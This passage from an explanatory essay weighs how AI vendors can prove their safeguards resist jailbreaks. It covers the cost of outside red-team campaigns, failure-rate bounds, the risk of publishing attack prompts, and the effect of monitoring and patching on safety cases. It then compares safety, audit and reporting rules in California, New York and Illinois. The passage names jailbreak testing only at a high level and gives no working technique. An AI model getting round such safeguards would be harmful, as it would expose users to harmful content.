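Testing like this costs money that a small developer may not have. In the bank's example, the messages would cost about $126 at one cent each, and the time of the outside testers and the reader would cost about $23,500 at an assumed $100 an hour. Unlike a large vendor, a start-up with one customer can't spread that cost over many customers.

A small developer can still make a more limited claim. It could report that 100 campaigns produced no failures, give the 3% upper bound on the failure rate, and say that no outside experts took part. Clymer and colleagues offer versions of their method that take less effort, and they warn that overly cautious tests can raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. But a weak test is still weak evidence, even when the developer has a small budget. If 3% is too high for the bank, the vendor needs either more tests or a design that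 depends less on them.

Publishing the details of a test could also help attackers. A working jailbreak for a popular chatbot might endanger people, whereas attack code for an image classifier in a laboratory endangers hardly anyone. But most of the rewritten claim is useless to an attacker. The vendor can publish the threat model, the counts and the scoring rule, and show the attack prompts only to the bank and its testers. The AI Security Institute accepts that not everyone needs to see commercially sensitive details.

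Rando and colleagues acknowledge that complicated, partly secret defenses have protected users from harmful content, but they object that the secrecy stops researchers from testing these defenses properly, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. A vendor has a good reason to withhold its prompts from the public, but if it withholds them from every outside tester, it is asking the bank to trust the vendor's own evaluation.

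Developers can reasonably complain that worst-case tests ignore monitoring and rapid patching. If a developer notices an attack within an hour and blocks it within a day, the jailbreak may have done little harm. A test of a frozen system with monitoring switched off would miss this. The example safety case accounts for both, since bans add to the time an attacker needs and patches remove known methods.

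Patching should count for less when the harm happens quickly, as in the bank example, and it works only on attacks that somebody notices. In their test, Clymer and colleagues allow a patch after every three answers obtained or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, which is sooner than patches would arrive in real use. They justify this with experts' judgment that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If that judgment is wrong, the test overstates the safeguards' strength.

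### What three state laws require

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Their main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and concern catastrophic risks, such as weapons that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The laws almost certainly don't cover the bank's vendor.

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate before release, and uses outsiders to assess how effective they are (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

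The law leaves the content of those assessments to the developer. It sets no minimum number of tests, doesn't require adaptive attacks, and sets no maximum failure rate for safeguards. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025), which scored a draft from August 2025, found no specific requirements for robustness testing, and the final law has none either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

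New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists nearly the same contents for the framework, including using outsiders to assess safeguards. An earlier version required independent audits, but the final one doesn't, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
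|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Minimum evidence that safeguards work | None | None | None |

Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A late draft of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to experts in AI safety, and bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or accepting a fee that depends on the outcome. It also requires the developer to show the auditor unredacted documents and publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

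The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following its own framework, but the developer decides how much evidence to promise in that framework. A developer that promised adaptive attacks by outside experts could fail the audit for skipping them, while one that promised only a static test set could apparently pass by running that test and reporting the result.

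All three laws also prohibit some false or misleading statements. In California, a developer may not make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company might violate this rule if it claimed that its safeguards against biological weapons were robust after seeing its model refuse one request, particularly if its own unpublished tests had found failures. It might find it easier to argue good faith if it had never run such tests.

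Audits may spread beyond Illinois. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would have the government license organizations to audit large developers, and that Virginia has told officials to study a similar system. Until a law sets a standard of evidence, buyers have to set their own. The bank can put the rewritten claim into its contract, along with the right to repeat the tests and to cancel if the upper bound turns out to be too high.
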